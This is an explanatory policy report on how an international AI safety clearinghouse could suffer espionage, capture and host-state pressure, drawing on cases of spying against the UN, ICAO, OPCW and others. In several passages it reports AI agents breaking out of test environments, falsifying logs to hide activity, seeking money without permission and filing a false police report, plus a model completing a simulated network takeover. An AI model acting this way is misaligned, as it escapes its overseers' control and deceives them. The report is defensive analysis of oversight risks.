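# Espionage, capture and host-government pressure: the risks to an international AI safety clearinghouse

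## What would an AI safety clearinghouse hold, and who would want it?

An AI safety clearinghouse is a body that collects information about the failures and dangers of AI systems from many parties, holds it under agreed rules, and shares with each party what those rules allow it to see. Its contributors would mostly be frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. An international clearinghouse would take reports from labs in rival countries, above all the United States and China, and warn other labs about problems relevant to them. It would therefore hold in one place material that each contributor normally hides from the rest. Intelligence services would want the files, companies and governments would want a say in its decisions, and the host state could use its police and courts to put pressure on it. As of late 2026 nobody has built an international clearinghouse,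 so most of the evidence on these risks comes from international organisations that have handled other kinds of secrets.

The clearinghouse's daily work would be fairly mundane. When a lab finds that one of its AI systems has caused harm, escaped its limits or nearly done so, it would file an incident report. Staff would check the report with the lab, judge how serious the incident is, remove details that would identify the lab or reveal trade secrets, and decide what to share with whom. A lab running the same faulty software might receive the technical details that day, while a government might get a short summary and everyone else might see the incident only as part of a yearly count.

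Rival labs have a selfish reason to take part, because each sees only its own accidents. Arab 48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) reports that Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, compared the idea with aviation, where the whole industry learns from the study of each crash. He added that countries can share reports without adopting the same regulations. Labs have reason not to tell competitors about a failure directly, since a competitor could use the admission in its sales pitch, but a clearinghouse can pass on the warning without naming the lab. It also reduces paperwork, since eight labs would need 28 two-way agreements to swap reports directly but only eight agreements with a clearinghouse.

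Governments worry more about misreading each other. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said that if AI agents from one country broke into the other's infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the attack was not deliberate. There is a Cold War precedent for helping a rival avoid accidents. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, with the Soviet Union (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, but much of what an AI clearinghouse would hold could not be shared without revealing secrets.

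### What exists in late 2026

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the US and China announced a line for warning each other about AI accidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House text, which describes "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text contains the same commitment but uses "AI". According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's Commerce Ministry said the agreement came out of trade talks and named Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the leads of a wider AI dialogue.

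On 10 November, Bessent was still describing the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, and Washington had yet to publish its own account. Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer a call on the channel.

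Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its labs to report serious incidents, and then a threshold for telling the other government. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy before the September agreement, Karson and Koh argue against waiting for domestic reporting to mature, because risks are moving faster than regulators. They propose a voluntary channel that carries factual, technical information and leaves out attribution and intelligence exchange. They define an incident narrowly, as a discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. That definition suits a hotline, but it would exclude most near misses, which are a large part of what a clearinghouse would collect. A hotline between two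 governments also has no labs as members and does not pool incident reports.

The other initiative is *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed in October. It now has 420 signatories. They ask for an international body that would standardise ways of containing AI models and keep a record of containment failures, in which a model gets out of the restricted environment where its developers run it. Reporting would be compulsory, and the reports would eventually become public. The letter does not create this body or bind any company. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports his view that the recent incidents are mainly engineering failures. That view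 concerns how alarming the incidents are, and it doesn't count against recording them, since engineers record engineering failures too.

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, with Shanghai as its seat. There are also public databases, such as the OECD's AI incident monitor. The monitor works from press coverage, so a spy would gain nothing by breaking into it. Its entry *Tech Giants Warn of Surge in AI-Driven Cyberattacks, Urge Global Cyber Defense* (2026), for example, summarises a news story about an open letter. Bucknall and colleagues point out that data on incidents that never reached the press may be crucial for estimating risk. That non-public data would make a clearinghouse worth attacking.

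### What the files would be worth

The likely holdings differ a good deal in sensitivity. The table lists them roughly from those that could be shared most widely to those that should be shared least. The order is a judgement, and one badly written incident report could be more sensitive than everything listed below it.

| Holding | A rival state's intelligence service gains | A competing lab gains | A criminal gains |
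| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety methods | Techniques that make its own country's models easier to steer | Research it did not pay for | Hints about how safeguards work |
| Incident reports | A picture of where AI is in use and what breaks | Ammunition with customers and regulators | Misuses that have already worked once |
| Containment failures | The layout of a lab's defences and how fast its staff notice trouble | Clues to the skills of unreleased models | A route into the outside systems that the model entered |
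| Dangerous-capability results | An estimate of how far ahead or behind a country is | Research directions that pay off | The name of the model most worth stealing or tricking |
| Unfixed weaknesses in models | A working attack on systems that a rival government may use | A warning about its own models, if they share the flaw | A way past a model's refusals until the fix arrives |
| Identity of those who report | People to recruit or threaten | Staff to hire away, or a critic to discredit | Targets for blackmail and fake emails |

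The incidents of summer 2026 show what a containment file would hold. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes another case, in which a model tried to get at money without permission and uploaded malicious code to a software repository. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026), an Anthropic model under test sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide, and the company noticed two months later. A foreign service would have little use for the false report itself, but from the delay it could learn how long activity outside that lab's test environment can go unnoticed.

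The value of each holding changes over time. An unfixed weakness is worth most on the day someone files it and much less once the developer repairs the model, unless people have already downloaded the model, since their copies stay vulnerable. Capability results go stale as newer models appear. The name of an engineer who reported a failure against her employer's wishes never loses its value. The scientists' plan to publish reports "eventually" would therefore solve less of the problem than it seems to, because the danger lies between filing and publication, and some fields should never be published.

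A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A clearinghouse would find the results hard to handle because the score and the method behind it carry different risks. A thief could use the score to choose which model to target. The method often shows how to produce the dangerous behaviour, since testers have to coax it out of the model before they can measure it, and someone with worse intentions could follow the same steps.

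### Why safety information gives away capabilities

Sharing AI safety research can also help a rival build more capable models. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It makes a model less likely to misbehave but also far more useful, so a lab that learned the method through a safety exchange would come away with a better product. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief on unofficial US–China dialogues, adds the less obvious case of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

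Bucknall and colleagues sort the risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety into four categories, and all four apply to a clearinghouse. Cooperation may advance the global frontier of AI capabilities, as in the example above. It may help a rival more than it helps the leader. It may expose sensitive information about something other than AI, such as the detailed description of a power grid needed to study how well a model could attack it. And it may let a hostile partner do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in jointly built software. For a clearinghouse, this software would include the program labs use to submit their reports.

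They then rate areas of research, and judge verification and shared protocols easier areas for cooperation than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations. Protocols include standards for reporting AI incidents, but the rating covers only agreement on what an incident is and what a report should contain, not the reports themselves. It therefore doesn't show that incident reporting is a safe place to begin.

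Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, should tell the others in their international network. Thurnherr sorts information by whether it includes proprietary material and whether a leak could advance capabilities or harm national security. If neither is true, the information is a "No Brainer", and the institutes should share it by default. If either is clearly true, it is "High Trust", and they should withhold it or give it only to a trusted ally. Unclear cases fall in the "Gray Area" and are judged individually. Definitions of AI incidents are "No Brainers". Detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier labs are "High Trust" because they could reveal a company's vulnerabilities and make its models easier to steal. Results of tests on models that are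 not yet on the market are also "High Trust", while results shared after release and detailed testing methods are in the "Gray Area".

China was not in that network when Thurnherr wrote. If detailed incident reports were too sensitive to share among largely friendly governments, then sharing them with a body that has both American and Chinese members would require either a considerably stronger case or considerably less detailed reports. Thurnherr allows for less detailed reports, and any real clearinghouse would probably start with those. But another lab may not be able to work out what to fix from a warning with the technical detail removed.

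Analysts draw the lines in different places. Guest and Williams consider it fairly low-risk to share technical details of tests for abilities that would help a misaligned AI escape oversight. They also list some safety methods that do little to advance capabilities, such as detecting when a system behaves anomalously. Thurnherr's caution about testing methods concerns eliciting dangerous capabilities in general, so both positions can be right, and tests would have to be sorted one by one. All of these papers rely on categories and examples, and none measures how much a rival has gained from leaked safety information. Thurnherr calls the framework provisional.

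### Espionage, capture and government pressure

Espionage is the secret taking of information by someone with no right to it, through a hacked server or an insider, a person with authorised access who leaks, alters or withholds information. Capture is the steering of an organisation's decisions towards the interests of one government or company, and it can happen without any documents being leaked. Government pressure is a state's use, often open, of its legal, financial or police powers on the organisation, its staff or the labs that report to it. Security specialists divide what they protect into confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (whether anyone has altered it) and availability (whether its users can reach it).

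In an invented example, an unreleased model at an American lab finds during a hacking test that a server meant only for fetching software packages also passes on other traffic. The model reaches the internet, logs in to a Portuguese hospital's booking system with a password it found in public code, and stays there for 41 hours before an engineer notices. The lab's report to the clearinghouse describes the server fault, which three other labs probably share and have not fixed. It also gives the model's score on the hacking test and the engineer's name.

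A foreign intelligence service copies the file on the evening it arrives. The service now has a way to take data out of three labs' test networks for as long as the fault lasts, a good estimate of how well the newest American model can hack, and the name of someone who may be in trouble at work. Copying the file leaves the clearinghouse's records unchanged, so its staff may never learn that confidentiality has been lost.

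A clearinghouse's records can be corrupted without any theft. For example, a deputy director who owes the job to a lab's home state, the country whose law governs the lab, could have an incident regraded from serious to moderate. If the rules send out warnings only for serious incidents, the other labs would hear nothing, and the annual figures would make that country look safer than it is. The records would be wrong even though the change was properly authorised. Bucknall and colleagues observe that states and companies tend to use international standard-setting to advance their own interests, and a captured organisation could bias many gradings at once through its definition of "serious".

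Government pressure most obviously threatens the clearinghouse's availability. A lab's home state could forbid it to file at all, on national security grounds. The host state, where the clearinghouse is based, could freeze the clearinghouse's bank accounts or cut its network connection during a dispute, leaving labs elsewhere without a warning already on its server. The US government has already restricted similar sharing. For a time in 2026, it blocked American labs from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, a restriction that CNA reports it lifted in October.

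The pairings are loose. A spy who can write to the database can alter a grade, a captured director can hand over a file, and a host government that seizes a server can read its contents. The three threats are still worth treating separately because they need different defences. Encryption, for example, can protect files from a thief but not from a captured deputy director.

Labs will react to these risks before any disaster happens. Thurnherr warns that companies under no legal duty to share may withhold information from an institute that handles it carelessly, and the institute cannot ask for information it does not know exists. Something similar may already be happening domestically. According to a Reuters report that Tamindir summarises, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in September to let outside evaluators into their labs, and within weeks they were trying to limit what those evaluators could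 do with the information they collected. The companies did this even though the evaluators did not answer to a rival government.

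## How have intelligence services collected from international organisations?

Labs have grounds for this wariness. Governments have spied on international organisations since the founding of the United Nations, by intercepting messages, breaking into networks, tampering with equipment and using antennas in vehicles parked near the building. In Iraq in the 1990s, according to American press reports, US intelligence also worked under cover of a UN inspection team. Most of these operations became public because somebody leaked a document or made a mistake, so we can't infer much from the known cases about how often spying happens or how well it works when nobody makes a mistake. They are better evidence of how spies gain access and how slowly victims tend to notice.

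### Interception

Eavesdropping on the UN began before its founding conference. *The Long History of UN Espionage* (Davis and Isenberg, 2003) recounts the academic Stephen Schlesinger's research on that conference, which adopted the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945. US officials had intercepted the coded cables that other governments sent to their embassies. Washington therefore knew the negotiating positions of all 49 countries before the delegates arrived, and it got a charter largely to its own design.

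In early 2003 the United States and Britain wanted the UN Security Council to authorise war in Iraq, and several members were undecided. On 31 January an official at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications, wrote to colleagues about a "surge" in surveillance of the council's members other than the US and Britain. According to CBS News' *U.S. Snooped On U.N. Members*, the official's memo named Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan, and the official wanted to know their voting plans, negotiating positions and alliances. The effort would peak around 5 February, when Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case. The official also told staff to use existing surveillance of countries outside the council, so at least some of the access was already in place.

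The operation became public because Katharine Gun, who worked for British intelligence, leaked the memo to The Observer, not because the UN uncovered it. Britain prosecuted her but dropped the case in February 2004, offering no evidence. The attribution is fairly firm, since The Observer said it had verified the memo and Britain had little reason to prosecute someone for leaking a forgery. Nobody has published what the surge produced, but it did not win the Americans the vote. CBS News' *Brits, U.S. Accused Of U.N. Spying* says they withdrew the resolution because they expected either a French veto or a majority against it.

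The claim that Britain bugged Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, is harder to assess. Clare Short, a former member of Tony Blair's cabinet, said in a radio interview in February 2004 that she had read transcripts of Annan's conversations from before the Iraq war. Blair called the allegation irresponsible but would not say whether it was true. The UN replied that such spying, if it had happened, was illegal under the 1946 convention that protects the organisation. A day later, DW's *U.N. Spy Allegations Widen* (2004) cited unnamed sources who said that the phone of Hans Blix, the chief weapons inspector, had also been bugged. No transcript or listening device has come to light. The public evidence about Annan is the word of one former minister who was in a position to know. Blair's refusal to confirm or deny her claim is weak evidence either way, because British governments routinely refuse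 to comment on intelligence.

In July 2009 the US State Department sent its diplomats a list of what American intelligence wanted to know about the UN, in a cable that WikiLeaks published in 2010. The list replaced one from 2004, according to the cable's opening lines, which Scoop reprinted. It included passwords and personal encryption keys for the networks UN officials used, and biometric data on officials up to Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, according to The Nation's *WikiLeaks Reveals State Department Pushed Diplomats to Spy*. Common Dreams (2010) describes a 2008 cable that also sought the account details and passwords of foreign diplomats in Paraguay.

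American officials denied that their diplomats had spied but did not dispute that the cables were genuine, the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported. Former diplomats told the newspaper that staff rarely if ever followed such requests. The cable is therefore strong evidence of what the US wanted but weak evidence of what it got. The request for passwords still matters because a password is useful mainly for opening an account later, and a diplomat who learns a UN official's login has completed the first step of hacking the account.

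Later leaks suggest that interception continued. Deen, in *When US Spies Read Russian Lips in the Security Council Chamber*, recalls Der Spiegel's report that the NSA had cracked the encryption on the UN's internal video conferences, and that the number of decrypted communications rose from 12 to 458 in just under three weeks. In 2023 a batch of leaked American intelligence reports included a private conversation between Secretary-General António Guterres and his deputy, in which she said she didn't trust Kenya's president. The UN's spokesman said Guterres was not surprised that people listened in on him, but the UN was surprised that those responsible had been careless enough to let the conversation become public.

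A clearinghouse would be exposed in much the same way, because its staff would often check incident reports with labs by phone or video. If a reviewer asked a lab's engineers which server the model escaped through, an eavesdropper would learn the most sensitive detail in the file without breaking into the database. Member governments arguing over whether an incident counts as serious would be a more traditional target, for the same reason the six undecided delegations were in 2003.

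### Network intrusion

A break-in can give an intelligence service everything people have written down, so it doesn't have to rely on what they happen to say when it is listening. Five intrusions since 2016 are publicly documented well enough to compare.

| Intrusion | Way in | Time before discovery | Who raised the alarm | How the public learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International Civil Aviation Organization, 2016 | Unclear | Perhaps a year | Outside analysts | Press, from leaked documents, in 2019 |
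| UN offices in Geneva and Vienna, 2019 | Flaw in document-sharing software | About a month | UN technical staff | Press, from a leaked report, in 2020 |
| UN management software, 2021 | Stolen staff logins | Unclear; intruders active for about four months | A security company, though the UN said it already knew | Press, in 2021 |
| International Criminal Court, 2023 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | The court | The court's own statement, within days |
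| International Criminal Court, 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | The court | The court's own statement, within days |

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency in Montreal that sets standards for air travel. SecurityWeek's *UN Aviation Agency Concealed Serious Hack* summarises internal documents about a hack of the agency, which Canada's public broadcaster obtained. In November 2016 hackers were using ICAO's servers for a watering-hole attack, in which the attacker plants malicious code on a website that the real targets visit. Within 30 minutes they had infected at least one member state's website, Turkey's. They also controlled ICAO's mail server and its administrators' accounts, which gave them the passwords of more than 2,000 users and let them read, send or delete those users' email.

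The warning about the attack came from outside ICAO, but reports differ on who raised it. SecurityWeek credits Lockheed Martin, the American aircraft and weapons maker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Risks to Aviation 'Grossly Inaccurate,' says ICAO* credits an analyst at the Aviation Information Sharing and Analysis Center, who flagged the attack on 22 November. The centre is a kind of clearinghouse, through which aviation companies pool warnings about cyberattacks. If the second account is right, the centre noticed before ICAO did that the UN regulator was infecting people's computers.

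After the hack, ICAO asked a UN-affiliated technology agency in New York for help, but left the agency's emails unanswered for days and sent it data it could not use. Two weeks passed before anyone knew how far the hackers had got. An independent investigation in 2017 found that ICAO's antivirus software had identified the malware a year before the attack, and that staff still had not cleaned the infected computers. Security Affairs' *Only now we known that International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) was hacked* reports that, according to the documents, four members of the technology team tried to hide evidence of their incompetence. Unnamed sources said that Secretary General Fang Liu rejected internal advice to investigate them.

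ICAO called the reports greatly exaggerated. It argued that a standards body with no role in running flights could not put aviation at risk through poor data security. That argument overlooks that the hackers targeted ICAO partly to reach its visitors through a watering-hole attack. Press accounts attribute the attack to a Chinese hacking group that security companies call Emissary Panda or LuckyMouse. The public evidence rests largely on the group's known preference for watering-hole attacks, which other groups also use, and does not establish who gave the orders.

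A second dispute at ICAO concerned a 2017 cybersecurity incident. The organisation's treasury officer wanted to warn the Royal Bank of Canada, whose systems connected to ICAO's. In December 2021 ICAO dismissed James Wan, deputy director of its administration bureau. Its stated reasons included a finding by UN investigators that he had obstructed the inquiry and stopped the officer from telling the bank. The ICAO Appeals Board could not find this in the investigators' report (*James Wan v. Secretary General of the International Civil Aviation Organization*, 2022). The investigators had concluded only that Wan approved the internal investigation but delayed reporting outside the organisation until he had conclusive evidence of the source.

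The witnesses disagreed about the rest. The former information security officer said Wan had told her to stop digging, and a staff member described an anonymous phone call with a warning to drop the matter. Wan said he had kept the investigation going when others wanted to close it, and had refused to rely on assumptions to report a cyberattack. The United Nations Appeals Tribunal's *James Wan v. Secretary General of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (2024) upheld Wan's dismissal for undisclosed conflicts of interest, which were unrelated to the hacking. It also confirmed that ICAO had listed the obstruction finding in error.

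Nobody has proved a cover-up in the 2017 case, but Wan's own account is still worrying for a clearinghouse. Waiting for conclusive evidence sounds reasonable but leaves everyone else exposed in the meantime. If details of a lab's unfixed fault may have leaked, the lab needs to know on the day somebody suspects it. The clearinghouse's managers would decide when to tell the lab, and they would also be the people most embarrassed by doing so.

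The UN's European offices kept quiet about a larger break-in. In July 2019 hackers exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and the UN noticed in August. Associated Press' *Leaked report shows United Nations suffered sophisticated hack* describes a confidential UN report leaked to The New Humanitarian, a news organisation. The hackers compromised 42 servers, nearly all in Geneva and Vienna, and technicians considered another 25 suspicious. A security researcher who read the report thought the hackers had entered through a system for tracking anti-corruption work at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. They reached the accounts of domain administrators, who control every other account on a network, and cleared the logs that would have recorded their activity.

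Without the logs, the UN could not establish what it had lost. Aamir's *Report reveals hackers infiltrated UN servers in Geneva and Vienna last year* gives an estimate of 400 gigabytes, but this doesn't show what the data contained. A UN official thought the careful clearing of the logs pointed to a possible state sponsor. Jake Williams, a former US government hacker, agreed that the operation looked like espionage, but said the best hackers edit logs instead of clearing them, because a gap alerts defenders. The UN said it did not have enough information to name anyone.

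Adams reports in *Leaked Report Reveals United Nations Suffered Major Data Breach* that UN managers told staff to reset their passwords but not why. GIJN notes that the UN did not tell its staff or the public about the breach until the leak made it news in January 2020. The UN's legal immunity exempts it from the breach-notification laws that would bind a company, so no regulator could require it to disclose the breach. Meanwhile, people kept using the network. Ian Richards, who headed the UN staff council, pointed out that those potentially affected included colleagues who interviewed witnesses to human rights abuses and investigated the war in Syria.

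The UN Human Rights Office was the most sensitive office affected. Its *Clarification of circumstances surrounding hacking of OHCHR* (2020) says that the hackers reached a self-contained part of its system that held no confidential data, and took the directory of staff user IDs but no passwords. Williams, however, read the leaked report as showing that the hackers had compromised the system that manages permissions across the office's whole domain. Even if the office is right, an intelligence service could use a staff directory to choose targets for fake emails. At a clearinghouse, those targets could include the analysts who know which lab filed which report.

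In 2021 intruders got into the UN's systems through its project management software, probably using staff usernames and passwords bought on the dark web. Cyber Law Toolkit's *UN data breach (2021)* gives 5 April as the first reported access and 7 August as the last date on which the attackers were allegedly active. Other sellers were still offering the same logins in July. *UN data breach (2021)* also records that the software had no two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone, until that month, so a username and password were enough to log in. Nobody has identified the intruders, who could as easily have been criminals as spies.

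The International Criminal Court in The Hague has disclosed two cyberattacks, each within days of detecting it. In September 2023, six months after its judges issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin, the court announced that it had detected unusual activity on its network. A month later it said that the attack had been targeted and sophisticated, that its aim was espionage, and that the evidence did not yet show who was responsible. At the end of June 2025 it announced a second sophisticated attack, which it said it had contained. The court has not told the public how the attackers got in or what they took, so outsiders cannot judge the damage. But its announcements gave witnesses and governments a reason to be careful straight away, whereas people who dealt with the UN's Geneva offices in 2019 had no such warning for five months.

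### Suppliers and close access

An intelligence service can gain access to an organisation when its own government or an ally builds the organisation's offices. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China had paid for and a Chinese state company had built, had been sending data to servers in Shanghai every night between midnight and two in the morning. The newspaper said the transfers began when the building opened in 2012 and continued until January 2017, when technicians noticed that the network was busiest at hours when the offices were empty. The African Union replaced its servers, and a search found microphones in desks and walls, but the organisation told the public nothing for a year.

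China's ambassador called the story absurd, and the African Union's chair, Moussa Faki Mahamat, also denied it. Le Monde relied on unnamed sources and did not publish the traffic records, so the case remains an allegation, though a detailed one. Faki's denial is limited evidence against it, because his organisation depended on Chinese money and had good reason to avoid a quarrel. In December 2020 Reuters reported on an internal African Union memo about another leak, in which suspected Chinese hackers were copying footage from the headquarters' security cameras. Japanese researchers had spotted the leak and alerted the organisation.

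A clearinghouse is unlikely to accept a free building from China or the United States, but it would still buy cloud storage, video-call software and a reporting system for labs. Most of the leading suppliers are under Chinese or US jurisdiction. Choosing a supplier from a neutral country would not guarantee safety. The CIA secretly owned the Swiss firm Crypto AG while it sold cipher machines to governments around the world. Buying from both countries would not solve the problem either, because a spy needs only one weak supplier.

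When no supplier will help, an intelligence service can send people to the organisation's building. On 10 April 2018 four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, arrived in the Netherlands on diplomatic passports. Three days later Dutch intelligence caught them in a hotel car park next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The boot of their rented car contained equipment for intercepting the OPCW's Wi-Fi and stealing its users' logins, with an antenna hidden under a coat. At the time the OPCW was examining the nerve agent used against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, and an alleged chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma.

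The Dutch expelled the men that day and publicised the case in October, showing photographs of the equipment and the officers' passports. Russia said the trip was routine. The attribution is unusually firm, and the officers are not publicly known to have obtained anything from the OPCW. They failed because the Dutch service, rather than the OPCW, caught them. The service had British help and acted because it was protecting an organisation on Dutch soil. An organisation with a few dozen staff cannot follow foreign officers from an airport to a car park. A clearinghouse would need a capable host to do that, which means relying on a government that could also spy on it.

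### Spying under cover of the organisation's mission

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. Its inspectors could go almost anywhere and watched suspect sites through remote cameras. Iraq complained for years that UNSCOM was full of American and British spies, and in early 1999 American newspapers reported that this was partly true. According to the Washington Post's most detailed account, for three years US intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the relay system for UNSCOM's cameras and used it to listen to the Iraqi military without telling UNSCOM.

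Deen recounts that Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, flatly denied that his team had spied for anyone. His denial is compatible with the newspapers' reports, since an agency can use an organisation as cover without its head knowing. US officials told the New York Times that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Inspection and espionage were also hard to separate, because UNSCOM had asked friendly governments to help it listen to the Iraqi units that were hiding weapons from it, and the same intercepted conversation could help an inspector find a missile and an air force find a bunker.

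UNSCOM's inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, so the spying reports were not solely to blame for the gap in inspections that followed. But the reports made it much harder to send UNSCOM back. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors would be UN employees instead of officials on loan from governments. The United States had gained some intercepts, but Iraq went nearly four years without inspections, which did not resume until November 2002.

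In 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Iran had obtained confidential documents in the early 2000s from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Senior Iranian officials had circulated the documents while preparing answers to the agency's inspectors. The evidence came from an archive that Israeli agents had stolen from Tehran in 2018, so it reached the public through Israel, a party to the conflict. The IAEA later supported the central claim, telling its member states in a May 2025 report that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. How Iran obtained them remains unclear.

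An inspected party that can read the inspector's notes knows what questions to expect and which lies the inspector will believe. Similarly, a lab that saw a clearinghouse reviewer's draft assessment of its incident report would learn which parts of its account the reviewer doubted, and could make them more convincing before the follow-up call.

In June 2025 Iranian media published what they said were captured documents showing that the IAEA had worked with Israel and given it the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, some of whom Israel had since killed. No independent party has publicly confirmed this. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and within weeks Iran had passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The strikes and Iran's anger over a critical vote by the IAEA's board would probably have been enough to cause the suspension, but the accusation of spying gave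 the government a reason it could offer its public.

UNSCOM could not clear its name because the main charge against it was largely true. To Iran, a false charge against the IAEA may look much the same as a true one. A clearinghouse with American and Chinese members should expect one government to accuse it of working for the other, possibly as a pretext for withdrawing its labs. It could not disprove the charge by opening its files, because they are meant to be confidential. It could answer the charge better if it kept a record, open to inspectors from both countries, of every question its staff asked a lab and the safety reason for asking. Staff could easily justify asking how a model got out of its test environment, but a question about how many chips trained the model would look odd.

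### Attacks run by AI

All of the break-ins above happened before AI systems could carry out much of a network attack themselves. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a simulated company network. The attack required 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model was the first to complete all 32 steps, and did so in three of ten attempts.

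The simulation was easier than a real target in some ways, because no security staff defended it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute reasonably said it could not tell from these tests whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, but the record of international organisations suggests that this may be the wrong comparison. ICAO left malware on its computers for a year after its antivirus software had found it, and the UN did not have two-factor authentication on an important system until 2021. An attacker with the tested model's skills might find some real organisations little harder to break into than the simulation. AI companies have also released more capable models since April.

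The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so on a live network, and they falsified logs, whereas the human hackers in Geneva had cleared them. If Williams is right that editing logs is the mark of the best hackers, a skill that once suggested a major intelligence service may become fairly common. Attacks would also be harder to attribute, because investigators identify groups partly by their habits, and attackers who use the same model may share habits.

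The effort an attack takes probably changes more than the attackers' skill. A human team that spends a month inside one network cannot spend that month on another, so an obscure secretariat with 40 employees could once hope that nobody would bother with it. When an attack takes only a few hours of computing, a service can try every organisation on its list, and then all their suppliers. A clearinghouse would be high on the list anyway because of what it holds, but it would also face smaller states and criminals who previously could not have spared the people.

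For a small organisation, the most useful defences against all this are routine. It needs to install security fixes within hours of their release, because attackers can use a model to start searching for unpatched systems the same day. Its logs should go directly to a separate machine that its own administrators cannot alter, so that an attacker who takes over their accounts cannot erase the evidence. And since 40 people cannot watch a network all night, the system must be able to cut off suspicious accounts automatically, even though this will sometimes lock out an analyst in another time zone who is handling a real emergency.

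The clearinghouse would also want to use AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems before an attacker does. The strongest models come from the companies whose accidents it would record. Unless it ran a model on its own machines, it would have to give one lab's product access to its network, and probably to some of the files that other labs had sent in confidence.

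## When do staff pass information to their governments?

The clearinghouse's employees would also need access to those confidential files, and they could pass on secrets without breaking into anything. An analyst who has read a lab's incident report could describe it to a diplomat over lunch, and network logs would not record the conversation. International organisations have faced this problem since the UN was founded, and they have relied mainly on staff promising to keep information confidential.

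### The promise and the pressures on it

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and obliges member states not to try to influence them. Article 101 puts competence and integrity first in hiring, but also calls for recruiting from as many parts of the world as possible. New staff take an oath that repeats the rule on instructions. The UN's staff regulations add that employees must not give any government unpublished information they learned through their work, even after they leave. A clearinghouse could copy these rules almost word for word.

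Secondment, in which a government lends its own official to the organisation, provides expertise the organisation might not be able to hire. But seconded staff may find their oath to the organisation harder to keep, because they usually return to their old jobs after a few years. Their next promotion therefore depends on superiors at home, who may well ask about the work. Governments can also put pressure on staff who are not seconded, for example by delaying a passport renewal or asking about a relative whose job depends on the state. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to support state intelligence work and makes no exception for those who have sworn an oath to an international organisation.

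Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet citizen seconded to the UN by his government, applied for asylum in the United States in February 1983. The UN did not renew his contract when it ended that December. The UN's staff tribunal upheld the decision, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice declined to overturn the tribunal's ruling. Other seconded staff could reasonably conclude that their UN jobs depended on staying in their governments' favour.

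### Soviet staff at the United Nations

The most detailed public account of a government running its nationals inside an international organisation is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985). It says that 800 Soviet citizens worked for the UN and its agencies, although its table adds up to 773. They included 469 at the UN itself, 69 at the International Atomic Energy Agency and 20 at the International Civil Aviation Organization.

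According to the committee, Moscow nominated these Soviet employees, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved each one, and the UN took them on secondment. New employees reported to the Soviet diplomatic mission before starting work. From then on the mission supervised them, wrote the performance reviews that counted toward their careers at home, and wanted a report of every contact with a foreigner. Each employee also wrote an annual report estimating how valuable the post was to the Soviet Union.

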